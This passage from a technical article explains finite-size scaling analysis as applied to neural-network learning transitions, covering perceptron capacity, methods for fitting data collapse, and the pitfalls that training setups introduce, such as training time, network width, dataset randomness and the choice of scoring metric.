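| Parity machine | 2 | 0.992 ± 0.005 | 1.02 ± 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Parity machine | 3 | 0.998 ± 0.005 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Parity machine | 4 | 0.999 ± 0.008 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.12 |
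| Parity machine | 5 | 0.983 ± 0.009 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.07 |

A short calculation explains the parity results. Reversing all the weights of any two hidden perceptrons leaves the product of signs unchanged, so solutions come in groups of 2^(K − 1). If the groups succeed or fail independently, which is only roughly true, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − exp(−2^(N − P − K + 1)). This depends on N and P only through N − P = (1 − α)N, so α_c = 1 and ν = 1, and the drop spans the same number of patterns at every network size. At α = 1 the formula gives 0.39, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06 for K = 2 to 5, very close to the measured heights.

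The results for the single perceptron were less satisfactory. In 1989 the physicists Krauth and Mézard had calculated a critical point of 0.833 with the replica method, which is powerful but not rigorously proven. Nadler and Fink's value was 0.796, and they suggested that the calculation was inadequate if finite-size scaling holds. They also doubted earlier simulations that had given values near 0.83, most of which lacked error estimates.

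Ding and Sun later proved that the critical point is at least 0.833, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that it is at most 0.833, though each proof assumed a numerical condition that nobody had rigorously checked. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, claims to have verified both conditions with computer assistance, which would put the critical point at 0.83308 for the Gaussian patterns that Nadler and Fink used. According to the manuscript, the proof still awaits peer review and independent reproduction. If the proof holds, the finite-size estimate is too low by nearly four times its stated error.

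Small systems are the likely cause. Nadler and Fink estimated their errors by resampling the data, which accounts for the scatter from using a limited number of random sets. It doesn't account for the terms that the plain scaling form leaves out. They saw the curves cross near α = 0.8 and fall onto one another after rescaling, but Korutcheva and Tonchev state that the curves for binary weights don't all intersect at the same point. A drift in the crossing point too small to visibly spoil the collapse at N ≤ 30 could still shift the estimated critical point by 0.04.

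### Generalisation error

Storing patterns is different from learning a rule. Cover also asked how often stored patterns determine the label of a new one. In a large perceptron with α below 2, they almost never do, because some weights that fit all the stored patterns give the new one +1 and others give it −1. For labelings that can still be stored above α = 2, his count implies that the fraction of new patterns with undetermined labels falls as 1/(α − 1), to one half at α = 3.

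A perceptron cannot learn to predict random labels for new patterns. To study generalisation, Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, therefore took their labels from a second perceptron, the teacher, which guarantees that a solution exists at every α. They trained a student perceptron with a procedure designed to minimise the generalisation error, the probability of mislabelling a new pattern. They tested seven values of α from 1 to 14, with at least seven network sizes for each value and between 500 and 20,000 training sets for each combination of α and size.

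At fixed α, the average error was slightly lower in small networks, by an amount proportional to 1/N, and its spread across training sets shrank as 1/√N. These finite-size effects don't involve a sharpening transition, since the error approaches a smooth curve in α as N grows, while the storable fraction becomes a step. N times the variance, the analogue of the susceptibility, levels off as it does at a smooth crossover. Closer agreement between runs in larger networks is therefore not evidence of a transition.

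Measured against the number of patterns, the size of the 1/N correction grew with α up to about α = 2 and was constant above that. Buhot and colleagues thought this change might be connected with the storage capacity, but they had no theory of the correction.

### Whether training finds the weights

Cover's formula counts the labelings for which suitable weights exist. It doesn't model training, so it cannot predict when a network trained by gradient descent will succeed. With continuous weights, the classic perceptron training rule always finds a solution in a finite number of steps if one exists, but that number can be very large. Nadler and Fink note that the average learning time diverges near α_c, much as magnets respond more slowly near their critical temperature. As with grokking, the measured threshold therefore depends on the number of steps allowed. Here, allowing too few steps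 would place it too low.

With binary weights, solutions that exist are even harder to find, which is why Nadler and Fink enumerated every setting of the weights. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that at every positive α nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires changing at least a fixed share of the N weights. A procedure that flips a few weights at a time therefore cannot move between typical solutions without mislabeling some patterns on the way.

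## Fitting the critical point and the exponents

Most networks have no exact formula like Cover's, so researchers have to estimate f_c, ν and β from measured curves. They usually search numerically for the values that bring the rescaled curves closest together. The search always returns some best values, even if the change is a smooth crossover, so researchers spend much of their effort checking whether those values describe a real transition.

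### The procedure

The data are measurements of an order parameter m, each with a standard error, at several values of the control parameter f and several sizes N. N can be any size variable the researcher chooses.

1. Choose trial values of f_c, ν and β. If the raw curves cross, the crossing gives a first guess for f_c and the slopes there give one for ν.
2. Rescale every point. Its horizontal coordinate becomes x = (f − f_c)N^(1/ν) and its height becomes y = mN^(β/ν). Multiply its standard error by N^(β/ν) too.
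3. For each size, interpolate between the rescaled points to get a curve.
4. Measure the vertical gap between each point and the curves for the other sizes, wherever those curves extend far enough. Combine the gaps into a single number, the mismatch.
5. Change the trial values and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mismatch stops falling.
6. Resample the data and repeat the fit a few hundred times. The spread of the fitted values is the statistical error.
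7. Repeat the fit on narrower windows around x = 0, and again without the smallest size.

Statisticians call step 6 bootstrapping. For each f and N, the researcher draws training runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. The researcher should draw whole runs, because the accuracies at neighbouring steps of a run are not independent.

As in Nadler and Fink's fit for binary weights, bootstrapping doesn't account for correction terms that the scaling form leaves out. Step 7 is a test for these terms. If ν drifts steadily as you narrow the window or drop the small sizes, correction terms are still affecting the fit, and the last value of ν is probably not the limit.

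### Measuring the mismatch

In 2001, Bhattacharjee and Seno, in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, proposed a formula to replace judging a collapse by eye. In the notation used here, it is

P_b = [ (1/M) Σ_p Σ_(j≠p) Σ_i |m_ij N_j^(β/ν) − E_p(x_ij)|^q ]^(1/q).

Here m_ij is the i-th measurement at size N_j, x_ij is its rescaled horizontal coordinate, and E_p is the curve interpolated through the rescaled points for size N_p. Each size's curve serves in turn as the reference. The innermost sum covers only the points within the range of that curve, so the fit never relies on extrapolation. M is the total number of comparisons. P_b is zero for a perfect collapse. Bhattacharjee and Seno set q = 1, which makes P_b the average vertical gap.

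They estimated the error bars from how sharply P_b rises around its minimum. If shifting an exponent by δ multiplies P_b by r, its error is δ/√(2 ln r), with δ set to 1% of the exponent. For an exponent of 1, a 3% rise in P_b gives an error of 0.04, and a 23-fold rise gives 0.004. They reported these two errors for one exponent of an exactly solved model, using noise-free data for sizes from 10 to 90. The larger error came from the model's exact formula and the smaller from data generated with its limiting scaling function, so the width of the minimum reflected corrections to scaling, not noise. In a second solved model, they found 1/ν = 0.945 ± 0.02 where the exact value is 1, so the error bar was much too small. *Localization renormalization and quantum Hall systems* (Andrews, Reiss and colleagues, 2023) still uses similar error bars, based on 1% fluctuations of a collapse measure about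 its minimum.

When β is free, P_b can also fall without the curves agreeing any better. Making β/ν very negative shrinks all the rescaled heights towards zero, and the gaps between the curves shrink with them. The search therefore has to start near sensible values and stay there.

In 2004, Houdayer and Hartmann, in *Low-temperature behavior of two-dimensional Gaussian Ising spin glasses*, largely closed this loophole by measuring each gap in units of its own uncertainty:

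S = (1/M) Σ (y_ij − Y_ij)² / (dy_ij² + dY_ij²).

For each point, the procedure finds the neighbouring points to its left and right in the data for each of the other sizes and fits a straight line through them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Y is the height of that line at the point's x, and dy and dY are the standard errors of y and Y. M is now the number of points compared. If the curves collapse, the typical gap between y and Y is about as large as its uncertainty, and S is close to 1. A value far above 1 means the curves differ by more than noise can explain, while a value far below 1 suggests that the stated errors are too large.

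Melchert (2009) describes *autoScale.py*, a free program that minimises S with the downhill simplex method. With three unknowns, the method keeps four sets of trial values and repeatedly tries to replace the worst. It needs no derivatives but can get stuck in a local minimum, so Melchert advises restarting from other guesses and looking at the plot. He also recommends at least three sizes. In his percolation test on grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells per side, the program gave p_c = 0.59269 ± 0.00007, 1/ν = 0.748 ± 0.007 and β/ν = 0.105 ± 0.001. All three are within one error bar of the accepted values.

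The program gets its error bars by moving a parameter away from its best value until S has risen by one. Because S is an average over M points, this raises the sum of squares by M, whereas a standard least-squares error corresponds to a rise of one. If the points are independent, the program's error bars are therefore too wide by a factor of about √M, or roughly seven for 50 points.

Both P_b and S depend on a rule for joining the points, which works badly where the points are sparse and the curve bends. An older approach fits a polynomial to all the rescaled points, but a polynomial of low degree only suits a narrow region around f_c. Harada (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in the Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena*, avoided both problems with a Gaussian process, a statistical model for an unknown smooth curve. It treats the heights at any set of positions as jointly normal, with covariance

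K(x_i, x_j) = θ₀² exp(−(x_i − x_j)² / (2θ₁²)).

Two points should have nearly the same height if they are much closer together than θ₁, and almost unrelated heights if they are much further apart. Measurement error adds to the variance of each point. For any trial values of f_c, ν and β, the model gives the joint probability density of the rescaled heights. Wrong values put points from different sizes side by side at different heights, which is very improbable under the model. An optimizer searches for the values that make the data most probable, adjusting θ₀ and θ₁ at the same time. The error bars show the spread of many sets of values drawn in proportion to their probability.

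Harada tested the Gaussian process method on the two-dimensional Ising model, with grid sizes of 64, 128 and 256. Using 86 points, he found 1/ν = 0.996 ± 0.002, against an exact value of 1. A least-squares fit with a quadratic curve could use only the 24 points nearest the transition and gave 1.00 ± 0.02. The Gaussian process gave 0.997 ± 0.002 even without those 24 points. On a triangular grid it gave 0.989 ± 0.004, nearly three error bars below the exact value, and Harada suggested that corrections to scaling might be needed over such a wide range.

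The computing time for this Gaussian process fit grows with the cube of the number of data points. To reduce it, Yoneda and Harada (2022), in *Neural Network Approach to Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena*, replaced the Gaussian process with a small neural network that learns the master curve in time proportional to the number of points. The Gaussian process is fast enough for a few hundred points.

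### A small fit to the perceptron

With the exact perceptron curves, for example, the critical point is α_c = 2 and no vertical rescaling is needed, so the search only has to find ν. A perceptron with N = 25 can produce a fraction 0.248 of all labelings at α = 2.2. Each trial ν determines the values of α at N = 100 and N = 400 that have the same rescaled coordinate, x = (α − 2)N^(1/ν), as this point. If ν is right, the fractions at those values should match 0.248.

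| Trial ν | N = 25 | N = 100 | N = 400 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.248 at α = 2.2 | 0.363 at α = 2.05 | 0.430 at α = 2.0125 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.248 at α = 2.2 | 0.245 at α = 2.1 | 0.242 at α = 2.05 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.248 at α = 2.2 | 0.17 at α = 2.14 | 0.084 at α = 2.1 | 0.11 |

With ν = 1, the points for the larger networks are too close to the critical point, and their fractions are too near one half. With ν = 4, the points are too far from the critical point. The last column shows P_b with q = 1, evaluated at this single x, and ν = 2 clearly fits best.

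In a finer search, the fractions for N = 25 and N = 400 match exactly at ν = 1.96, slightly below 2. A search starting from α = 1.8, on the other side of the transition, gives ν = 2.07. These curves contain no noise, so the deviations from 2 come entirely from the correction of order 1/√N, which shifts the estimate in opposite directions on the two sides. A fit that uses points from both sides gets closer to 2 than a fit to either side alone.

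Noise makes it harder to reject wrong values. Suppose a researcher estimates each fraction by testing 1,000 random sets of patterns. With ν = 4, the gap between the smallest and largest networks is ten times its standard error. With 20 sets per point, the gap is 1.4 times its standard error, and at this x the researcher couldn't rule out ν = 4. When error bars are large, S will be close to 1 for a wide range of exponents, so a low S is strong evidence for the fitted values only if S rises steeply for other values.

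### How a fit can mislead

The perceptron fit was easy partly because α_c was known. Suppose it isn't, and the researcher has only N = 25 and N = 100, measured only above the transition. About a quarter of labelings are possible at α = 2.2 for the smaller network and at α = 2.1 for the larger. Any α_c below 2.1 can bring these two points together if

ν = ln 4 / ln[(2.2 − α_c)/(2.1 − α_c)].

Choosing α_c = 1.9 gives ν = 3.4, α_c = 2 gives ν = 2, and α_c = 2.05 gives ν = 1.3, so an error in the exponent hides an error in the critical point. Points below the transition help reveal the error because the same shift in α_c changes their fitted ν in the opposite direction. With α_c = 2.05, they would need ν = 2.7 rather than 1.3.

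Even complete curves at two sizes are not enough. Suppose accuracy follows a sigmoid with centre c₁ and width w₁ at one size, and c₂ and w₂ at a larger one. If the larger system has the narrower curve, the two can always be made to coincide by setting

f_c = (c₂w₁ − c₁w₂)/(w₁ − w₂) and ν = ln(N₂/N₁)/ln(w₁/w₂).

For example, invented values of 0.50 for the centre and 0.05 for the width at N = 50, and 0.42 and 0.03 at N = 100, give f_c = 0.30 and ν = 1.36 with a perfect collapse. Two sizes provide only two centres and two widths, and matching them leaves the fit with no degrees of freedom.

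With more sizes, sigmoids still collapse perfectly if their centres follow f_c + AN^(−1/ν) and their widths follow BN^(−1/ν), because (f − c)/w then equals (x − A)/B at every size. This is true whatever causes the two power laws. For example, suppose a student takes an exam with N unrelated questions, answers each correctly with probability f, and passes with more than half marks. The chance of passing rises from near 0 to near 1 around f = 0.5, over a width proportional to 1/√N, so the curves collapse with f_c = 0.5 and ν = 2. The rise does get sharper as N grows, but this comes from adding up independent answers and applying a pass mark, while the student's skill f changes smoothly. A good collapse therefore doesn't establish that the parts of a system act together.

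A fitted f_c close to zero needs care. If f_c = 0, the rescaled coordinate is fN^(1/ν), which is f divided by a threshold proportional to N^(−1/ν). The fit is then threshold rescaling, which can't show that the change sharpens relative to the threshold.

The fitted exponent can also depend on which temperatures and system sizes are included. Houdayer and Hartmann studied a spin glass, a magnet in which the couplings between neighbours are random, and found that no single ν would collapse their Binder cumulants over the full temperature range. Fitting the large grids at the lowest temperatures gave 1/ν = 0.295 ± 0.03, with S = 1.28. Fitting higher temperatures, with somewhat smaller grids included, gave 0.38, but S was 6.6, which indicates a poor collapse. They thought this second fit explained why earlier studies of small systems had reported such high values of 1/ν.

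A fit that leaves out a needed correction term stays wrong even with more precise data. Harada (2014), in *Kernel method for corrections to scaling*, generated artificial data for four system sizes from 8 to 24, with known exponents and a correction of at least 4% at the critical point. As he reduced the noise, the plain Gaussian-process fit quickly converged to wrong values. A fit that included a correction term converged to the right ones, but only when the noise was below about a tenth of the correction. If the order parameter were the fraction of training runs that succeed, with a value near one half, this would require a standard error of about 0.002 and therefore about 60,000 runs per point, which few training experiments could manage.

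The correction term must also have a restricted form. If the master curve can depend on N in any way, it can reproduce each measured curve, and every data set collapses. Harada allows only a smooth function of x multiplied by N^(−ω), plus terms in higher powers of N^(−ω) if the data can support them.

### Checking the result

The fitted f_c can be checked against an estimate from crossings, which needs no trial values of ν or β. Apte, Ashmore and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Deep learning lattice gauge theories*. They computed the lowest-energy states of a model from particle physics with neural networks, then located its transition by minimising P_b, with bootstrapped error bars. Their ν of 0.630 ± 0.003 agrees with the best known value. The collapse gave a critical coupling of 0.7546 ± 0.0008, but the crossings extrapolated to 0.7564, and other researchers' earlier simulations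 had given 0.7571. They describe the collapse value as within two standard deviations of those simulations, though by their own error bar the difference is about three. They attribute the difference to neglected corrections. A precise and accurate exponent therefore doesn't guarantee an equally good estimate of the critical point.

A stricter test is to leave out the largest size, fit the rest, and predict the missing curve. The largest size is the best one to hold out because it is closest to the infinite limit and furthest from the data used in the fit. For the perceptron, the false solution with α_c = 1.9 and ν = 3.4 predicts that a network with N = 400 can produce about a quarter of labelings at α = 2.033, but the true fraction is 0.32. With 1,000 random sets of patterns, the difference is about five standard errors, so the test would reject this solution even though it fits N = 25 and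 N = 100 well.

The scaling form should also be compared with an alternative that has the same number of parameters, since an extra parameter almost always improves a fit. For the two invented sigmoids, the scaling form makes the width a power law, BN^(−1/ν), with two parameters. A smooth crossover might instead have a width of w_∞ + a/N, which also has two. Setting w_∞ = 0.01 and a = 2 reproduces both measured widths exactly. At N = 200, the power law predicts a width of 0.018 and the crossover predicts 0.020, a difference that noise could easily hide. At N = 800, the predictions are 0.0065 and 0.0125, so one width is nearly twice the other. Sizes from 50 to 200, a factor of four, are therefore too close together to separate the two laws here, but extending the range to 800, a factor of 16, makes the difference much easier to detect.

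## What the rescaling assumes about a training run

A fit can pass all these checks and still mislead, because the scaling form makes assumptions that hold in most physics simulations but often fail in training. It assumes that the systems differ only in size, that no second scale interferes, and that each system has settled before the measurement. It also assumes that the averages cover the right kind of randomness and that the measured quantity reflects the transition being studied.

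### Changing only the size

A larger percolation grid is a larger version of the same system, because only L changes and the rule for filling cells stays the same. Several quantities could count as a neural network's size, including width (the number of units in each layer), depth (the number of layers), parameter count and the number of training examples. Bi and colleagues argue that changing the width, depth or parameter count produces a different class of model instead of a larger version of the same one, so they keep the architecture fixed and enlarge the task.

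The problem is clearest when networks differ in width. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) describes networks whose output at the start of training is scaled by a factor α. If α stays fixed while the width h grows, the network approaches lazy training, where each weight barely moves and the network acts like a fixed statistical method. If α shrinks as 1/√h, the weights keep moving substantially and the units learn to respond to features of the data. Making a network 16 times as wide therefore requires dividing α by four to stay in the same regime. Otherwise the curves for wide and narrow networks can differ in shape, and rescaling the axes won't make them coincide.

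Even a fixed architecture changes slightly with the task. Bi and colleagues' transformer has a width of 128, so each extra symbol adds about 128 parameters to each of the input and output layers. Their smallest task uses 53 symbols and their largest uses 397, which adds about 88,000 parameters to a network that starts with roughly 400,000.

Parameters and data can also act together, as two companion studies from 2019 found. They are *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, by Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, and *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, by Geiger, Spigler and colleagues. Both compare training to jamming, in which beads are packed into a box until they can no longer avoid pressing on one another and the loose packing becomes rigid. In this comparison, each training example is a constraint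 and each parameter is a freedom to satisfy it. An example is satisfied if the network classifies it correctly by a set margin. Both studies trained networks with the hinge loss, a measure of error that is zero exactly when every example is satisfied, just as the energy of a packing is zero when no beads overlap.

With random inputs and random labels, the smallest number of parameters N* that could fit P examples grew in proportion to P. It hardly depended on the depth of the network or the number of inputs. The threshold therefore stays at the same ratio P/N for every network size, which makes P/N a sensible control parameter.

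When the network had to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even, N* was smaller than for random data and grew more slowly than P. Spigler and colleagues could not rule out that N* levels off. If N* grew as √P, to take a hypothetical case, the threshold ratio P/N* would also grow as √P, and curves plotted against P/N would shift steadily to the right as the training set grew. A steady shift like this suggests that P/N is the wrong control parameter.

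Spigler and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing N by the measured N*(P). The error on held-out digits peaks sharply at N*, and the peaks for three training set sizes lined up after this division. This is threshold rescaling, so it doesn't show whether the peak narrows.

Geiger and colleagues also examined the transition itself on random data. They trained networks of about 8,000 parameters for ten million steps and measured the ratio of unsatisfied examples to parameters. The ratio was zero when P/N was below 2.8 and more than 0.7 when P/N was above 2.9, but it scattered widely in between. Almost all the scatter disappeared when they plotted the ratio against the final loss instead of P/N. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers followed one curve, which stayed well above zero as the loss approached zero.

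One explanation is that each run has its own threshold, so two runs with the same P/N can be at different distances from their thresholds. The loss measures that distance separately for each run. But the loss is an outcome of training, so a researcher can't set it in advance. The plot is good evidence of a jump, but it can't show at what P/N the jump occurs. It also can't show whether the transition narrows with size, since the networks all had about the same number of parameters.

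### A second scale

The derivation of the scaling form compared the correlation length with a single length, the side of the system. A thin magnetic film has a second length, its thickness. The film behaves like a three-dimensional magnet while the correlation length is smaller than the thickness, and like a two-dimensional one once the correlation length exceeds the thickness. Exponents fitted to narrow films would therefore differ from those fitted to wide ones.

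In training, the network's capacity can play the role of the thickness. Bi and colleagues warn that task size and capacity would compete if the number of symbols, p, went far beyond the range they studied. That range already extends past the network's width of 128. Because 128 dimensions allow at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, the network could give every symbol its own perpendicular direction at p = 127 but not at p = 149. This may not matter if the network represents the symbols using fewer dimensions than one per symbol.

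Memorisation capacity might set a limit at larger p. The random-data networks in the jamming study could fit about 2.8 yes-or-no labels per parameter. If a transformer can memorise as much, and an answer chosen from p symbols counts as log₂ p yes-or-no labels, then a network trained on 40% of the table could no longer memorise its training set beyond about 650 symbols, only 1.6 times the largest p studied. This estimate is very rough because it applies a number from one architecture to another. A network that cannot memorise its training set cannot grok in the usual sense, so an extrapolation to infinite p at fixed width would at some point describe a different phenomenon.

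With W for the width of the network, the scaling form becomes

m = p^(−β/ν) F[(f − f_c)p^(1/ν), p/W].

The curves collapse if the researcher keeps p/W constant, or if W is large enough not to affect the result. Training a few networks at twice the width, with α adjusted to match, would show whether width still matters. Without such a test, the warning sign is a trend that changes partway through the range of sizes, as when a steady threshold begins to rise. Corrections to scaling can also make estimates drift, but they fade as systems grow, whereas the effect of limited capacity gets worse.

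### A settled state

Physicists usually wait for a simulated magnet to reach equilibrium before they measure it. Near a critical point, the wait gets longer. Take again the magnet in which every moment interacts with every other, with its probability proportional to exp[−N(atm² + bm⁴)]. Suppose that m moves downhill in the bracketed expression at a speed proportional to the slope. Its rate of change with the number of steps s is then

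dm/ds = −2atm − 4bm³.

For small m the first term dominates, and m decays over about 1/(2at) steps. Halving t, the distance to the critical temperature, doubles this decay time. The width of the transition shrinks as N^(−1/2), so the decay time within the transition grows as N^(1/2), and a system 100 times as large needs a run ten times as long.

If some systems have not settled, the number of training steps T has to enter the scaling form as a further variable:

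m = N^(−β/ν) F[(f − f_c)N^(1/ν), T/N^z].

The relaxation time grows with size as N^z, and z is 1/2 for this magnet. A researcher can let the run length T grow as N^z, or run every system for so long that T no longer affects the results. If T is the same for every size, the larger systems are at an earlier stage of their relaxation, which can shift their thresholds and change the apparent ν.

The jamming experiments show this effect of training time. When Geiger and colleagues trained for too few steps, they found no transition for large P, because some errors always remained. With longer runs, the relation between N* and P became closer to linear. Even after ten million steps, runs with P/N between 2.8 and 2.9 were still changing. Geiger and colleagues attribute the scatter in this range to the slowing down that is usual near a critical point, while Spigler and colleagues attribute similar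 scatter to finite size. An experiment could separate these two causes, because longer runs would reduce scatter from slowing down and larger networks would reduce scatter from finite size.

Some training runs never settle, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero only as the network's outputs grow without limit. Once the network fits all its examples, its weights keep growing until someone stops the run. Both jamming studies note that this cut-off blurs the transition. The choice of stopping point can even remove the peak in held-out error at N*, which disappeared when Spigler and colleagues took the lowest error reached during each run instead of the final one.

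In grokking experiments, it's hard to tell whether a network that hasn't grokked never will or just needs more training. Bi and colleagues trained for up to 40,000 steps and averaged their order parameter over the last 40 measurements, which cover about 1,000 steps. They checked that the parameter had stabilised before ending a run early, but only in runs that had already grokked. A network that would grok later could give an equally steady average. Power and colleagues' division run had barely begun to improve after 100,000 steps.

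A fixed number of steps also gives larger tasks less training per example. With 40% of the table in the training set and 512 examples per step, 40,000 steps go through the training set about 2,300 times for 149 symbols but about 325 times for 397. If the number of passes matters, the measured threshold for the larger task will be too high. The simplest check is to double the length of the runs and see whether f_c and ν change.

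Sometimes waiting longer doesn't help, as the logic puzzle 3-SAT shows. It has N true-or-false variables and a list of random clauses. Each clause lists three variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three must take its listed value. For large N, solutions almost always exist up to about 4.2 clauses per variable. Altarelli and colleagues describe a simple search that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. Below about 2.7 clauses per variable, it typically finds a solution in a number of steps proportional to N. Above that, the number of steps grows exponentially with N.

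A researcher who allowed, say, 1,000 steps per variable would find a transition near 2.7 that sharpens with size. This transition would be real for the search but would not show when solutions exist. A threshold in a training experiment may likewise depend on the optimiser as well as the data and the network.

### Random starts and random datasets

Physicists who study magnets with impurities average over two kinds of randomness. Heat makes the magnetisation fluctuate within one sample, and different samples have their impurities in different places. Neural network training has two similar kinds of randomness. Runs on the same dataset differ in their random starting parameters and the order of the examples, which is like the fluctuation within one sample. Choosing a new random set of training examples is like taking a new sample of the material.

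The exponent can depend on whether the researcher averages over starts on a single dataset or over different datasets as well. For example, suppose that the share of successful starts on any one dataset rises over a width of 2/N, and that the threshold varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.2/√N.

| N | Width over starts on one dataset | Scatter of thresholds between datasets |
|---|---|---|
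| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

The widths give ν = 1 when many runs at each size share one dataset and begin from different starting points. If every run uses a new dataset, the averaged curve in large systems is about as wide as the scatter between datasets, which gives ν = 2. Both values are correct, ν = 1 for the transition on a fixed dataset and ν = 2 for the average over datasets.

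The first design also locates f_c poorly. At N = 10,000, the single dataset's threshold is typically 0.002 away from the average, which is ten times the width of its curve. Adding more starts would measure the curve more precisely but wouldn't correct its position. Narrow curves whose positions shift irregularly from size to size are a sign that the choice of dataset matters.

Bi and colleagues used one split of the table for all 50 starts at each task size and training fraction. As they say, their fluctuations measure the variation in starts and optimisation on a fixed dataset. Their runs therefore can't be used to estimate how much another split would have moved the curve. Ten splits with five starts each would also take 50 runs and would give an estimate of both kinds of variation, though the measurement on any one split would be less precise.

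### How sharp a change can be when the data are random

Random sampling limits how sharply the outcome can change with the training fraction. Suppose each of M possible examples enters the training set independently with probability f. The fraction that actually enters has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/M), which is 0.005 for a table with 97 symbols, or 9,409 equations, at f = 0.4. Two values of f much closer together than this produce almost the same distribution of training sets, so no outcome can be likely at one value and unlikely at the other, whatever the network does with the data. The transition must therefore have a width of at least order M^(−1/2).

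Chayes, Chayes, Fisher and Spencer (1986), in *Finite-size scaling and correlation lengths for disordered systems*, proved a bound of this kind for a large class of disordered materials. In d dimensions, the finite-size exponent must satisfy ν ≥ 2/d when the size variable is the side L. When it is the number of sites, N = L^d, the bound becomes ν ≥ 2. In the grokking example, M corresponds to N. Because M = p², the minimum width is of order 1/p, so an exponent defined in terms of the number of symbols, p, only has to be at least 1.

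Pázmándi, Scalettar and Zimányi, in *Revisiting the Theory of Finite Size Scaling in Disordered Systems*, argue that the bound comes from the method of averaging, not from the material. The proof relies on the number of impurities varying from sample to sample. If every sample has exactly the same number, their version of the argument gives only ν ≥ 1/d, or ν ≥ 1 in terms of N. They also propose measuring each sample's distance from its own critical point before averaging.

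They tested this on a model of interacting particles whose exact exponent is 1 in terms of N, using 64, 128 and 256 sites. Ordinary averaging over 1,024 samples gave an exponent of about 3 and an imperfect collapse. Aligning each sample by its own critical point gave a convincing collapse with the exact exponent, using only 16 samples. *Critical Behavior of Charge Density Waves Below Threshold* reports a similar difference for ripples of electric charge held in place by impurities. The exponent is 2/d across a collection of samples but apparently 1/d within individual samples.

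However, a fixed count doesn't always remove the bound. Wilson's *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* considers random formulas with k variables in each clause. Experiments had suggested that ν was about 1.5 for k = 3 and fell to about 1.05 for k = 6, but Wilson proved that ν, if well defined, is at least 2 for every k, even if every formula has exactly the same number of clauses.

The proof relies on clauses that don't affect whether a solution exists, which Wilson calls bystanders. If a clause contains a variable that appears nowhere else, setting that variable satisfies the clause without affecting the rest of the formula. If clauses are drawn at random from a long list in which a fixed share are bystanders, the number of relevant clauses fluctuates by an amount proportional to √N, even though the total number drawn is fixed. Only the relevant clauses decide whether a solution exists,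 so drawing one more clause changes the probability of a solution by at most order 1/√N. It therefore takes at least order √N extra clauses for the probability to fall from near 1 to near 0, so the width of the transition in clauses per variable is at least of order N^(−1/2).

The bound is extremely weak in small systems. Near the 3-SAT threshold, each variable appears in 12.6 clauses on average, so only about one clause in 100,000 is a bystander of this kind. Wilson's formula then implies that the fall from 90% to 10% takes at least 0.0012√N clauses, which is less than one clause until N reaches about 700,000. Experiments were limited to far smaller formulas because the time needed for a complete search grows exponentially with N near the threshold. The fitted exponents could therefore describe the measured sizes well and still be wrong in the limit of large N. Altarelli and colleagues also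 attribute the contradiction to corrections at small sizes.

Wilson's argument doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. In the parity machines with binary weights, every random pattern constrains all the weights. There are therefore no obvious bystanders, and the measured ν of about 1 doesn't violate the bound. In gradient training, every example changes the parameters at least slightly, but a similar bound might hold approximately if many examples have almost no effect on whether a network learns the rule.

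Neither bound applies to repeated runs on a single dataset, because the data are the same in every run, so an exponent below the bound is not a sign of error there. It would be suspicious in an experiment that drew a new training set for every run by including each example independently at random, because the sampling argument applies to that case whatever the network does.

### What to measure

A scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. According to Lubana and colleagues, Schaeffer and co-authors claimed in 2023 that emergent abilities in language models come from discontinuous metrics, and that the jumps disappear when models get partial credit. For arithmetic, one of their partial-credit scores was token edit distance, which compares an answer with the correct one digit by digit.

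Lubana and colleagues object that such a score can ignore the structure of the task. If the correct answer is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same token edit distance because each has one wrong digit, though 22 is much closer. They also cite three studies from 2024 in which continuous metrics improved suddenly as a model learned a new capability. This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, but those jumps could still be steep crossovers rather than transitions.

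Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, can produce sharpening by itself. If an answer has k tokens (digits or pieces of words) and the model gets each one right independently with probability a, the whole answer is right with probability a^k. The table shows how this score depends on a, and what happens to it if a follows the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u increases steadily with the control parameter.

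| Tokens in the answer | a at which half the answers are right | Width of the 10–90% climb, in a | u at which half the answers are right | Width of the 10–90% climb, in u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.022 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Plotted against the accuracy per token, a, the climb in a^k narrows as the answer length k grows. For large k, a^k is close to e^(−k(1 − a)), so the curves collapse when plotted against (1 − a)k, which is threshold rescaling of the error rate 1 − a. As with the exam of unrelated questions, a fit would give a critical point, here at a = 1 with ν = 1, although nothing in the model changes abruptly.

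As answers get longer, the rise in accuracy plotted against u narrows by about 30% and then stops narrowing, while its midpoint keeps moving to the right. So longer answers can sharpen the rise or mainly delay it, depending on how accuracy per token approaches 1. Errors in real answers are often correlated, since a mistake in one digit of a sum can cause an error in the next, so the effect may be weaker than in this calculation. A researcher can check for this effect by plotting accuracy per token for the same models, or by keeping answer length fixed while changing the size variable.

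A metric can also hide a jump. In the jamming experiments, the number of unsatisfied examples per parameter jumped to about 0.75 at the transition, but the number of misclassified examples rose smoothly from zero, and very slowly at first. Just past the threshold, the network still classified most of the unsatisfied examples correctly, though by less than the required margin, so training accuracy declined only gradually.

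## Grokking in modular arithmetic as the number of classes grows

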